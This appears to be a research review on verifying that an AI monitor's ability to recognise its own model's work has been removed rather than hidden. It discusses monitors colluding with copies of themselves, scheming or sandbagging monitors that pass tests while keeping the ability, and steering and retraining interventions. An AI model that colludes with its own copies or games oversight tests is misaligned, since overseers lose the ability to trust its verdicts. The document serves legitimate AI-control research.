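# Verifying that an AI monitor's self-recognition has been removed rather than concealed

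## What self-recognition in a monitor is, and why its removal has to be checked

An AI monitor is a language model that reviews the outputs or actions of another model (the worker) and flags those it judges harmful or wrong. Developers use monitors to check coding agents, email assistants and other systems that produce more work than people can read. The monitor receives a record of what the worker did, such as a proposed code change or a list of commands, and returns a verdict, often a score for risk or correctness. A bad enough score stops the action or sends it to a human reviewer. Everything else goes through, usually without human review.

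In many systems the worker and the monitor are the same model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday examples of coding agents that review their own requests to merge code and assistants that decide whether an action they have just proposed is safe to carry out. One reason for using the same model is convenience. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) notes another, which is that a weaker monitor may not understand what a stronger worker has done, whereas a second copy of the worker is equally capable.

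A second copy of the worker also writes the way the worker does, and it may be able to recognise the similarity. Self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish text or actions it produced from those of another author. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) regard it as a risk to any safeguard that uses a language model as a reviewer, because a model that recognises another copy's output might judge that output with a bias or collude with the copy. Researchers disagree about how well current models can do this, and the results depend heavily on how the experimenter asks.

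Here "own" can mean written by the same running instance, by the same model family, or by any AI. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, add that a model receives different instructions when it writes and when it judges, so it does not behave identically in the two roles. A monitor is usually a second copy of the same weights as the model it reviews, given a reviewer's instructions.

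### Bias and collusion

A monitor that recognizes a code change as its own might judge it more leniently, either innocently or deliberately. Recognition does no harm by itself, because the monitor could still reject the change.

Self-preference, the innocent version, is a model's tendency to judge its own output more favourably than output of equal quality by others. The definition specifies equal quality because a good model's work sometimes deserves to win. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a study of models that judge news summaries, counts a model's choice of its own summary as legitimate when reference judges agree with it, and as illegitimate when they prefer the competitor's. Similarly, a monitor should pass its own model's sound code, but not unsound code that it would have flagged from another source. Khullar and colleagues isolated a related effect by holding the action fixed and changing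 only how the conversation presented it. Monitors tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn, which could arise without any plan or motive.

A monitor colludes when it recognises wrongdoing but reports it as acceptable so that the wrongdoing escapes review. A biased monitor, by contrast, misjudges the work. It has no reason to treat a test specially, so its leniency should show up in any test that resembles ordinary use. A colluding monitor might report wrongdoing when it thinks it is being tested and let real wrongdoing through. Khullar and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis from earlier work, in which a model stays silent only when it infers that the action came from another copy of itself and is not part of an evaluation. Self-recognition would supply one of the cues for that inference.

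Recognizing its own work may make a monitor lenient, in which case removing the recognition should also remove the leniency. Mahbub and Feng provide some support for this. In comparisons where a judge's own answer was the wrong one, they found a correlation of 0.63 between picking that answer as its own and picking it as the better one. But the influence may also run the other way. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim authorship of whatever text they think is better, so a monitor might claim a piece of code as its own because it likes the code. Stopping it from claiming authorship would then leave that preference unchanged.

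### Four claims a developer might make

Suppression is any intervention meant to stop self-recognition, whether or not it succeeds. Removal is the outcome a developer hopes for: the monitor cannot use authorship in its verdicts and does not easily regain the ability. Concealment means the ability survives but does not show in the tests applied. It need not be intentional. If retraining changed only a monitor's answer to one question, the ability is still there, but a test based on that question misses it.

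A developer who announces that self-recognition is gone could mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. Self-report: the monitor no longer says that it recognises its own text.
2. Verdicts: the monitor's decisions to flag or pass no longer depend on who wrote the work.
3. Internal signal: the monitor's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) no longer hold a trace of authorship that a verdict could use.
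4. Relearning: the ability does not return cheaply when someone retrains the monitor.

A hypothetical case shows how much the self-report claim and the verdict claim can differ. A company's coding agent edits a payments system and deletes the check that stops a refund from exceeding the original payment. A second copy of the same model acts as the monitor and scores the change for risk from 0 to 10, and a human sees anything that scores 5 or more. When asked who wrote the code, the monitor answers that it looks like its own work. It scores the change 3, so no human sees it.

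The developer now retrains the monitor on several thousand examples in which the correct reply to "Did you write this?" is "I cannot tell." Afterwards the monitor gives that reply every time, including for the refund change, so the self-report claim holds. But it still gives the refund change a risk score of 3. When a different company's model writes a change with the same missing check, the monitor scores it 8 and a human catches it.

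This can happen without any deceit by the monitor. The retraining rewarded a particular answer to a particular question. That question isn't in the instructions for scoring risk, so whatever made familiar code look safe can still do so.

One pair of changes proves little, of course. The other model's code may have made the missing check easier to spot. A fair comparison needs many matched pairs, with the same flaws at the same level of difficulty, and it compares flag rates:

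authorship gap = flag rate on others' flawed work − flag rate on matched flawed work by the monitor's own model

If the monitor flags 85 of 100 flawed changes by other authors and 60 of 100 matched changes by its own model, the gap is 25 percentage points, and the verdict claim has failed.

Even so, a gap does not prove recognition. Mahbub and Feng found that judges also favour an answer because they agree with it, whatever its style. If the worker dropped the refund check because the model gives such checks little weight, the monitor will also give them little weight and miss the flaw, even without recognising who wrote the code. Fixing this shared blind spot requires a different reviewer or better training on that kind of flaw; suppressing self-recognition would not help. A gap of zero can also mislead, because a treated monitor that has become worse at finding flaws in general might flag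 40 of each hundred regardless of who wrote the code.

Testing a monitor's verdicts cannot establish the internal-signal claim, because the monitor may carry a clear trace of authorship without acting on it under any of the prompts the developer tried. Its verdicts would be even-handed in those tests, but a new prompt or kind of task could lead the monitor to use the trace. The relearning claim goes further and covers ability that remains latent in the weights. If a few steps of ordinary training can restore self-recognition, the developer's next update to the monitor may restore it by accident.

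A monitor can fail the self-report claim and still treat its own work fairly. It might openly identify that work but flag it at exactly the same rate as anyone else's, and most developers should prefer that monitor to the one in the refund case. Removal, as defined above, requires the verdict, internal-signal and relearning claims to all hold.

### Suppressing an output and forgetting

Machine unlearning researchers have faced the same problem for longer. They try to remove specified material from a trained model without having to train a new one. In the standard setup, the goal is to remove the influence of a forget set F, which is part of the training set D. Ideally, the resulting model matches one trained on D without F.

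The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the unwanted output under ordinary prompts, but the knowledge may remain in its parameters. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces are weaker, but partial recovery remains possible. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never saw the data it was meant to forget. Most of the methods the survey reviews achieve only behavioural suppression, and none reliably achieves true forgetting.

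The self-report and verdict claims concern behaviour, the internal-signal claim concerns representations, and the relearning claim concerns what the weights still hold. None of them amounts to a claim of true forgetting, which may not even be well defined for self-recognition. A developer can list the documents that taught a model about a dangerous pathogen, but nobody has such a list for the documents that taught it to recognise its own style. St. Amand and colleagues mention several possible sources, including comparisons of human and machine writing in the pretraining text and pressures in later training, but leave the origin open. Without a forget set, meaning a list of the documents to be forgotten, there is no clean model to use as a reference, even in principle.

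Shankar and colleagues also write in their survey that current benchmarks "can confirm when unlearning fails, but cannot certify when it succeeds". Each benchmark tries particular prompts or routes of recovery, and a pass covers only those. Tests of a monitor have the same limit. A reliable gap of 25 points on fair pairs refutes the verdict claim. A long run of tests with no gap supports the claim only for the authors, prompts and kinds of flaw tested, and the developer has to extrapolate to any others.

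### When the monitor may be trying to pass

So far we have assumed that the monitor isn't trying to influence the test result. A scheming monitor behaves well under observation in order to pursue hidden aims later, so it could flag its own model's wrongdoing whenever it suspected a test. A sandbagging monitor deliberately performs below its ability on a test, so it could answer authorship questions at chance while able to do much better. In either case, a passed test is ambiguous because the monitor would pass whether its self-recognition had been removed or concealed.

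Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem:

odds of removal after a pass = odds before × P(pass if removed) / P(pass if concealed)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a monitor without self-recognition passes the test 95% of the time, and a monitor that still has it but isn't scheming passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of removal by 9.5. But a scheming monitor that still has the ability and can spot the test may also pass 95% of the time. In that case the multiplier is 1, so the developer learns nothing from a pass. A failure is equally uninformative, because both monitors fail 5% of the time.

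Developers already face this difficulty with real models. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports low scores on tests of whether the model could carry out a side task without disclosing it. A variant trained to comply with harmful requests scored slightly lower, so Anthropic was reasonably confident that ordinary refusals were not reducing the scores. It could not rule out sandbagging from other motives, because it had not fine-tuned the model on the task itself and the model could probably tell that these were evaluations.

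A false pass can also happen without a hidden aim. Anthropic warns in the same document that a model trained directly on an alignment evaluation might learn to do well on it narrowly, so that its score no longer reflects how it behaves in comparable situations. The company therefore keeps its outer layer of audits and monitoring out of training, as a held-out test set. In the refund case, the developer trained on "Did you write this?", so that question can still reveal a failure, but a correct answer is now very little evidence that self-recognition has been removed.

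### What has been shown so far

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have verified the removal of self-recognition in a monitor. Rivera and colleagues come closest. They retrained colluding monitors, and part of the improvement carried over to wrongdoing outside the training. But they measured collusion rather than self-recognition, and they did not test whether the underlying rule was gone or only hidden. Mahbub and Feng lowered self-recognition by changing a few words in the text under review, which leaves the judge itself unchanged. When they went further and had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers had the same style, recognition and self-preference rose again. *Breaking the Mirror* intervenes on the judge's activations, but it targets self-preference in judging summaries.

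The evidence on the four claims therefore has to come from research on self-recognition, unlearning and sandbagging, and it transfers imperfectly. Most unlearning experiments concern facts, such as hazardous biology or the lives of fictitious authors. Self-recognition is a skill, possibly based on the same sense of style a monitor needs to read code at all, and it may be harder to remove than a fact.

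## How models recognise their own text, and what each method of suppression leaves in place

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own writing from that of other models and humans more often than chance, without training for the task. They investigated whether this recognition contributes to self-preference, but left open how the models did it. Later work suggests at least two mechanisms. In explicit recognition, the model forms a judgement about who wrote a text and can report it. In implicit recognition, the model predicts its own text with more confidence than other text, whether or not anyone asks about authorship. An intervention that targets one mechanism may leave the other intact.

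### The explicit route

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, studied how a small chat model made by Meta judges authorship. They took 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that the model had already attributed correctly and with high confidence. They asked the model about each text again, with "me" and "someone else" as the two choices, and kept the 290 pairs where it got both answers right. Then they recorded activations in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates, and took the average difference in activations between the model's own texts and the human ones. They also subtracted the part that reflected only the form of the answer, such as choosing "A" over "B". The result was one direction per layer, the self-recognition vector.

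An experimenter can use such a direction as a steering vector by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations as it runs. Adding it at layers 14 to 16 made the model claim authorship close to 100% of the time, whoever had written the text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship just as reliably. Adding the vector at layer 16 did not change answers to an unrelated question about recognising a person's name, so the effect wasn't a general push towards "yes". The vector also affected how the model processed a text, not only how it answered. When Ackerman and Panickssery added it only to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text under review, the model became more likely to identify that text as its own, even when it had to choose between two texts.

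In layers 4 to 6, the vector responds to features of the text itself, even in the base model, the version before chat training. By layer 16, the chat model has turned those features into a decision about authorship, which the base model does not do. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technically complex. So this model identifies text as its own partly by whether it sounds like a helpful assistant. Code changes and command logs rarely do, so the vector may carry less information about them.

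Adding the vector shows that it can produce a claim of authorship. To learn how far the model depends on it, Ackerman and Panickssery also projected it out, which deletes the part of the activations *h* that lies along the vector *v* (scaled to length 1):

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Deleting the vector reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model relies on the vector but can still claim authorship without it. Deleting it from the tokens of the text itself had much less effect. The model became less confident in the correct answer in 53 to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. Ackerman and Panickssery had not expected a vector built from a few hundred short texts to capture every sign of the model's style.

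### The implicit route

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the model is:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token and rises as more continuations become plausible.

G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that chat models are much more certain when they read their own text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Chat replies might be easier to predict, so G. and Lindsey gave five models the same 20 prompts and had each model read all five models' answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

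The gap depends on model size and training. It was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in models with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey traced it through the published training stages of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model. The base model had no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the gap appeared only when the text was in the assistant's own turn of the conversation. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, extended it to text in the user's turn and text with no chat formatting. Reinforcement learning widened it further. A monitor usually reads the worker's output as text supplied from outside, so the later training stages would make this signal present when it does its work.

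Part of the mechanism appears to be a representation of surprise, meaning how improbable the latest token was under the model's own prediction. Steering the activations towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards lower surprise reduced it. A model's own text contains few surprises for it, so the entropy of its predictions falls as it reads. G. and Lindsey do not claim to have identified the whole mechanism, and they list recognition of style and of the assistant's character as other likely parts.

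The implicit route could explain the leniency in the refund case. G. and Lindsey cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who attribute much of self-preference to judges favouring text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The same may hold for risk scores.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether the explicit route depends on surprise. A developer can prefill a model's reply by writing its opening and letting the model continue. Llama-3.1-70B could often report that the start of its answer had come from elsewhere. To find out how, the researchers altered the model's stored record of the user's prompt. In one case, the prompt asked for any food and the model chose one freely. When the researchers replaced the stored record of that prompt with one from a prompt about haggis, the model falsely reported a prefill. Such swaps produced false reports in all eight topics tested. The reverse swap, which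 made the stored prompt match a real prefill, suppressed detection in five. The model seems to compare what it had intended to write with the actual text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar check of earlier intentions against produced text as one way self-recognition might work.

G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the swap into the part within the model's entropy and surprise representations and the part outside them. Applying only the first part left the model's report unchanged, while applying only the second reproduced the full effect. An intervention on explicit reports of prefilling could therefore leave the surprise signal untouched.

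This result applies only partly to monitors. A second copy of the model that reviews a code change in a new conversation has no stored intention to compare the change with, unless it forms one while reading the task. G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts and models well behind the current frontier, and they did not test long records in which a model's own text alternates with files and tool output.

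### Familiar text that the model disclaims

Low entropy alone does not make a model claim to have written a text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion study, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short texts. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence news summaries and close to zero for human ones. It also gave close to zero for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, although it had memorised them and read them with very low entropy.

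In the rest of the study, G. instructed the same model to write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and then asked the default assistant which summaries it had written. The assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05. The best explanation for this pattern is how uncertain the assistant was on each persona's text, relative to the persona itself. The greater this relative uncertainty, the less often the assistant claimed the text (a correlation of −0.81).

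When the model judged authorship while playing a distinctive character, a different comparison worked better. The pirate's claims depended on how much more easily the pirate predicted a text than the default assistant did, regardless of who wrote it. G. tried every other persona as the point of comparison, and the assistant ranked among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. G. suggests that the model runs a rough likelihood-ratio test, weighing how probable the text is if "I" wrote it against how probable it is if the assistant did. G. labels this reading speculative and has not traced a circuit that performs the test.

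A likelihood ratio would at least explain why low entropy doesn't mark memorised texts as the model's own. The model assigns the Declaration of Independence a high probability, but that probability is just as high if the model is reading the text as if it is writing it, so the low entropy isn't evidence for either author.

The study also suggests that the two routes are not fully separate. G. lowered the model's claims of authorship from about 0.99 to about 0.05, for both human-written and self-written summaries, by steering along a direction linked to entropy. Entropy representations can therefore drive explicit claims about a text from outside the conversation, even though reports of prefilling don't rely on them. Most of the effect came from the tokens before the summary, and no single direction that G. measured tracked the model's claims closely. G. concludes that several partly redundant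 signals contribute to the judgement. If so, when a developer removes one signal, the others will probably compensate in part.

### Why the evidence of authorship cannot be wholly deleted

The likelihood ratio also shows how much evidence of authorship a text contains. Let *p* be the probability that the monitor's own model gives to each token, given the tokens before it, and let *q* be the probability under another author. For a text of *n* tokens, the log-likelihood ratio between "mine" and "another's" is

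L = Σ log [p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

with the sum running over all *n* tokens. A positive *L* favours "mine". If the monitor's model did write the text, the expected contribution of each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two authors' predictions:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when both authors assign the same probabilities. Writing *d* for its average over the text gives

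expected L = n × d

so the evidence grows in proportion to length. Suppose the two authors differ by 0.05 nats per token, a small and purely illustrative amount. Over 20 tokens the expected evidence is 1 nat, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Over 200 tokens it is 10 nats, or about 22,000 to 1 for a reader who began with even odds. Individual texts scatter around these values. The 0.05 is also not the entropy gap that G. and Lindsey measured, which compares one reader's confidence on different texts, whereas *d* compares two authors' predictions at the same point in one text.

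To remove this evidence, a developer would have to make the worker write exactly as other authors do, or make the monitor too poor at predicting text to notice the difference. A monitor that poor at prediction could hardly review code. The internal-signal claim can therefore only mean that any remaining evidence of authorship is in a form that the monitor does not use to reach its verdict and could not easily come to use. The stronger claim, that no such evidence remains anywhere, cannot be achieved.

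The calculation describes an ideal reader, but a real monitor has good access to *p* and must guess *q*. If *p* is closer to the real competitor than that guess is, the ratio will favour "mine" even on the competitor's text. Two findings suggest that this happens. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, Llama3-8b-Instruct could still distinguish its text from human text but lost most of its ability to distinguish it from other AI models' text. G.'s larger model claimed summaries by its own base version about as readily as it claimed its own.

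A monitor also does not always see the worker's instructions, and *p* depends on them. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) measured this effect by using perplexity, the average improbability a model assigns to a text's tokens, to separate four models' news summaries from human ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is chance, perplexity scored 97 to almost 100 when the model saw the original prompt, and 32 to 52 when it did not. A simple linear classifier reading the same models' activations still scored about 99 or higher without the prompt. Hiding the worker's instructions from a monitor would therefore spoil the perplexity cue but leave a clear trace in the monitor's activations, at least when the other author is human.

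A model may not use the evidence available to it when judging whether a text is its own. Ackerman and Panickssery compared perplexity with their model's judgements. In one set of texts, the model's own continuation had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs, so choosing the text with lower perplexity would almost always have identified the model's own. Yet the correlation between perplexity and the model's judgements was −0.04 in that set and did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison. G. and Lindsey offer their separate mechanisms as an explanation, though the later persona results show that entropy matters for explicit claims in a model almost nine times larger.

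Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found the same disconnection in three models with about 8 billion parameters. When shown one text at a time and asked whether they had written it, the models answered correctly 39 to 49% of the time on average. Yet the activations in their final layer were structured differently for their own texts than for others'. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to information lost when the model converts its final activations into probabilities for words. They built a classifier that inferred the author from the activations and then pushed the model towards the matching answer, which raised accuracy to between 66 and 88%. Because the classifier supplied the answer, the gain shows that the information was present, but not whether the models would ever have used it unaided.

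The developer gains something from this limit, since even overwhelming evidence of authorship need not affect a verdict.

### Training against recognition

Retraining is the most direct intervention. A developer can train the monitor to say that it cannot tell who wrote a text, as in the refund case, or train it on authorship questions with random answers marked as correct. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used random answers in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They built 2,000 examples, each with a news article and two summaries, one by the model in training and one by Anthropic's Claude, and randomly labelled one summary in each pair as the model's own.

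The experiments were designed to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Training on random authorship labels worsened the misalignment that such material caused. This is a concern for anyone who wants to suppress recognition in a monitor, because two of the four measures of misalignment test whether a model would disable oversight or frame a colleague. But the models had also received harmful training, so the finding does not show that random labels alone would corrupt a sound monitor.

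Conversely, harmful training reduced recognition to about chance in all but one of the combinations of model and dataset tested. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lost recognition in this way after training on insecure code, but still answered "Who are you?" correctly. A developer who sees a recognition score fall to chance after retraining should therefore ask whether the training removed only that ability or damaged the monitor more widely.

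Tagade and colleagues believe that recognition is tied to the character a model acquires in chat training, and that strengthening one protects the other. Their evidence is mixed. Training GPT-4.1 to recognise its own text reversed most of its misalignment, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. Recognition training did better when it came before the harmful material. It was then the only option that improved all four measures in GPT-4.1, although in one of the other models, training on correct medical advice prevented more of the harm from bad financial advice.

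As in the refund case, retraining on authorship questions makes those questions poor tests afterwards. The retraining may also change the decision that Ackerman and Panickssery located around layer 16, but it doesn't reward the monitor for losing its sense of which code is surprising, so this implicit route is the most likely to survive. Random labels add another problem, because a monitor that has learned to answer at random will score at chance whether or not it still recognises the text.

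A developer can instead train on the verdicts. *Breaking the Mirror* reports that preference training on a judge's choices between summaries corrected 49% of its unjustified choices of its own work, but also overturned 11% of the justified ones. This method targets leniency directly, so it can reduce leniency through either route. However, comparing verdicts on matched work is then no longer an independent test, at least for tasks that resemble the training.

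### Steering the monitor or projecting out a vector

Steering changes the monitor's activations each time it runs, without changing its weights. The main experiment on judges is in *Breaking the Mirror*, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose between its own news summaries and those of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers built four vectors, two by averaging the difference in activations between biased and unbiased choices, and two by searching for a vector that made the unbiased choice more likely. Three of the four reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary. Reminding the judge about self-preference in its instructions reversed none of them.

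The same four vectors also reversed between 47 and 93% of the choices in which the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. The two built by averaging reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary, 87 to 93% of the justified ones, and only 20 to 23% of its choices of the competitor. A judge that always picked the competitor would reverse all of the first two kinds and none of the third, so these vectors seem to have turned the bias against the judge's own summaries rather than removed it. To vote against its own summary so consistently, the steered judge must still respond to something that distinguishes the two summaries, whether authorship or a difference in style that goes with it. A monitor steered this way might flag its own model's sound code along with the unsound, and its authorship gap would be negative instead of zero.

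Unlike steering, projecting a vector out deletes one signal without pushing the model towards the opposite answer. But a single vector covers only part of the explicit route, since Llama3-8b-Instruct still made some claims of authorship after the projection, and it may miss the implicit route altogether. Both methods also weaken tests that rely on the same direction. A probe along the deleted vector will find nothing by construction, and the model's answers to authorship questions will shift for the same reason. The relearning claim fails because the ability returns as soon as someone switches the steering off.

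A model may also recover from steering while the steering is still being applied. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. It recovered in this way in 3.8% of trials, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. There were no such restarts in nearly 8,000 trials without steering. Instructing the large model to stop and get back on track when it noticed itself drifting raised its rate to 14.8%.

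Much of this has an ordinary explanation. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the same off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, so reading its own bad text was enough to trigger the restart. The steered model's behaviour after the restart is harder to explain. Although the steering was still active, the model stayed on topic better than it did after an equally long on-topic passage written for it. The recent text accounted for about half of the improvement.

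The finding is at most suggestive for monitors. A model can detect that a paragraph about body positions does not answer a question about probability, but a steered monitor's denial of authorship is less obviously wrong. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering on safety-relevant concepts. The risk is probably greater for a monitor that reasons at length before giving a score, because it has more chances to correct itself, and instructions to double-check its reasoning might have the same effect as the instruction in the experiment. A developer who relies on steering should at least test the monitor with the prompts and length of reasoning it will use in deployment.

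### Rewriting the text before review

The remaining option is to change what the monitor reads. Mahbub and Feng tested judges that compared answers to questions about long passages. They had a separate model replace two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms, which made the judges slightly worse at recognising their own answers and slightly more accurate when those answers were wrong. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, recognised its own answers 76.2% of the time before the replacement and 72.9% after it. Its accuracy in cases where its own answer was wrong rose from 28.3% to 31.4%.

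A worse answer would also attract fewer votes, so Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms had lowered the quality. Human raters found the original and edited versions equally good. Judges also reacted much more strongly when the edited answer was their own than when they judged the same edit as outsiders, so the effect does seem to depend on authorship.

The likelihood calculation suggests why replacing two words can weaken self-recognition but is not enough to remove it. Suppose each replacement is 20 times less likely under the monitor's model than under another author. Each then removes about 3 nats of evidence, so two replacements reduce the 10 nats in the earlier example to 4, and the odds drop from about 22,000 to 1 to about 55 to 1. In a 1,000-token code change, the same two edits would leave 44 of 50 nats.

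More thorough rewriting still leaves the content in place. Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment backfired because the judge could still tell which answer it agreed with. But style also has some influence of its own. In a further test, they swapped the explanations, so that each judge's chosen answer came with the competitor's explanation and the competitor's answer came with the judge's. The three strongest of the five models became more willing to accept the competitor's correct answer when it came with their own explanation. Similarly, a monitor may recognise how its model approaches a problem even after every variable name has changed.

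In a smaller experiment on code, another model rewrote each solution in a different style. Judges' accuracy rose or stayed the same against every competitor, and recognition fell in most comparisons, though in one it rose from 33% to 56%. The researchers discarded the roughly 2% of rewrites that gave different results on the problem's tests. A developer who rewrites real code for a monitor needs a stricter check. In the refund case, the worker deleted a safeguard. A rewriting model could restore it unnoticed, and the monitor would then approve a version of the code that isn't the one that will run. Ordinary tests would catch the difference only if one of them tried an excessive refund.

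Rewriting the text does not change the monitor, so both routes still work on any text that arrives unedited. If every test case passes through the rewriter, a low recognition score or a small authorship gap reflects both the rewriter and the monitor. To test the monitor alone, the developer has to run the same cases again with the original text.

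## Measuring recognition before and after the intervention

If the monitor in the refund case had always guessed at authorship, a chance score after retraining would be no evidence that the retraining worked. The developer therefore has to measure recognition before the intervention as well as after it, and the result depends heavily on the test. St. Amand and colleagues estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, picks its own text out of a pair 75% of the time when the other author is equally strong. When the same model reads one text at a time, their estimate was 51%, which is close to guessing, even though nobody had tried to suppress its self-recognition.

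### One text or a pair

In a pairwise test, the monitor gets two answers to the same task and has to pick the one its own model wrote. In an individual test, it gets a single answer and has to classify it as its model's or not. A developer needs both tests. Because the monitor can compare two answers in the pairwise test, that test is better at revealing a weak ability to recognize its model's work. The individual test is closer to real use, since a deployed monitor usually reads one piece of work at a time.

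Pairwise tests suffer from position bias, a tendency to pick the first or the second option regardless of its content. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* that position bias changes with the length and number of the answers, so a single correction factor would not work.

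Individual tests have a different weakness, which is that many models answer "not mine" to almost everything. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten models a collection of texts of which each had written a tenth. A model that always said no would have been right 90% of the time, and most of the ten did worse than that. GPT-5's written reasoning suggests one cause: it leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed unwise. Balanced accuracy corrects for such habits by giving equal weight to the two kinds of text:

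balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("mine" | own text) + P("not mine" | other text)]

A monitor that always says "not mine" scores ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%, however many of the texts are its own.

This correction isn't enough for a treated monitor, because one that has merely learned to deny authorship also scores 50%. The developer can check for remaining recognition by reading the probability that the monitor gives to "yes". Suppose it gives 2% for its own texts and 0.5% for everyone else's. It would always answer "no", but its probabilities would separate the two groups perfectly. GPT-4 behaved somewhat like this in tests by Panickssery and colleagues. It very rarely claimed a text as its own, but it was the only one of their three models that could tell authors apart when shown one text at a time. Ackerman and Panickssery scored models by how often "yes" was more probable after the model's own text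 than after the other author's.

### What surrounds the text, and who else wrote

St. Amand and colleagues tested recognition with the text under review placed either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier turns. Against an equally strong competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own text from a pair an estimated 54% of the time when the pair was in a user's message, and 69% when both texts were presented as its own earlier turns. The user's message is the right setting for testing a second copy that reviews work from outside. The other setting matters when a model checks its own actions within one conversation, but the result there can reflect where the text appears as well as who wrote it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports an experiment that put identical text in the assistant's, the user's and the system's turn. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal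 representations distinguished the assistant's turn from the other two, although the model need not have written the text in it.

The choice of competing author matters as much. Human text is usually the easiest to tell from the model's own. The self-recognition task in *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of cognitive tests, has a model choose between an original passage and a continuation. A monitor could do well on such a task just by telling AI writing from human writing, which would not help it favour its own model over a competitor's. The contrast set should therefore include text from other labs' models and, if the developer wants to know how narrow the ability is, from other versions of the same model.

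A text's length can also reveal its author, as Ackerman and Panickssery found when they trimmed all texts to the same length. On one dataset, trimming improved Llama3-8b-Instruct's score at distinguishing its own texts from human ones, because the human texts were longer and the model had tended to attribute longer texts to itself.

The problem is especially severe for code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had five commercial models solve short Python problems and pick their own solutions from pairs. Across 14 combinations of judge and competitor, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the judge's own solution was longer. GPT-5 picked its own code over Grok 4 Fast's 82% of the time, but always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 84% against DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions are short, and 31.5% against GPT-5, whose solutions are usually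 longer than Claude's. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, type annotations and local variable names. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to about chance, and the other two tracked a difference in length that remained. A simple trained classifier could still attribute most of the stripped pairs, so the code still contained evidence of authorship that these judges were not using.

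A developer can apply the same check with little effort by scoring rules such as "choose the longer one" on every test set. The test materials also need checking for clues to authorship. An early version of one of Barkhordar and Thapa's prompts listed the authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most judges scored 86 to 99% from the order alone. Commit messages and author fields in a code repository could reveal authorship in the same way. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels marking a text as the judge's own or another's alone shifted the judge's ratings of identical material.

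### The quality confound

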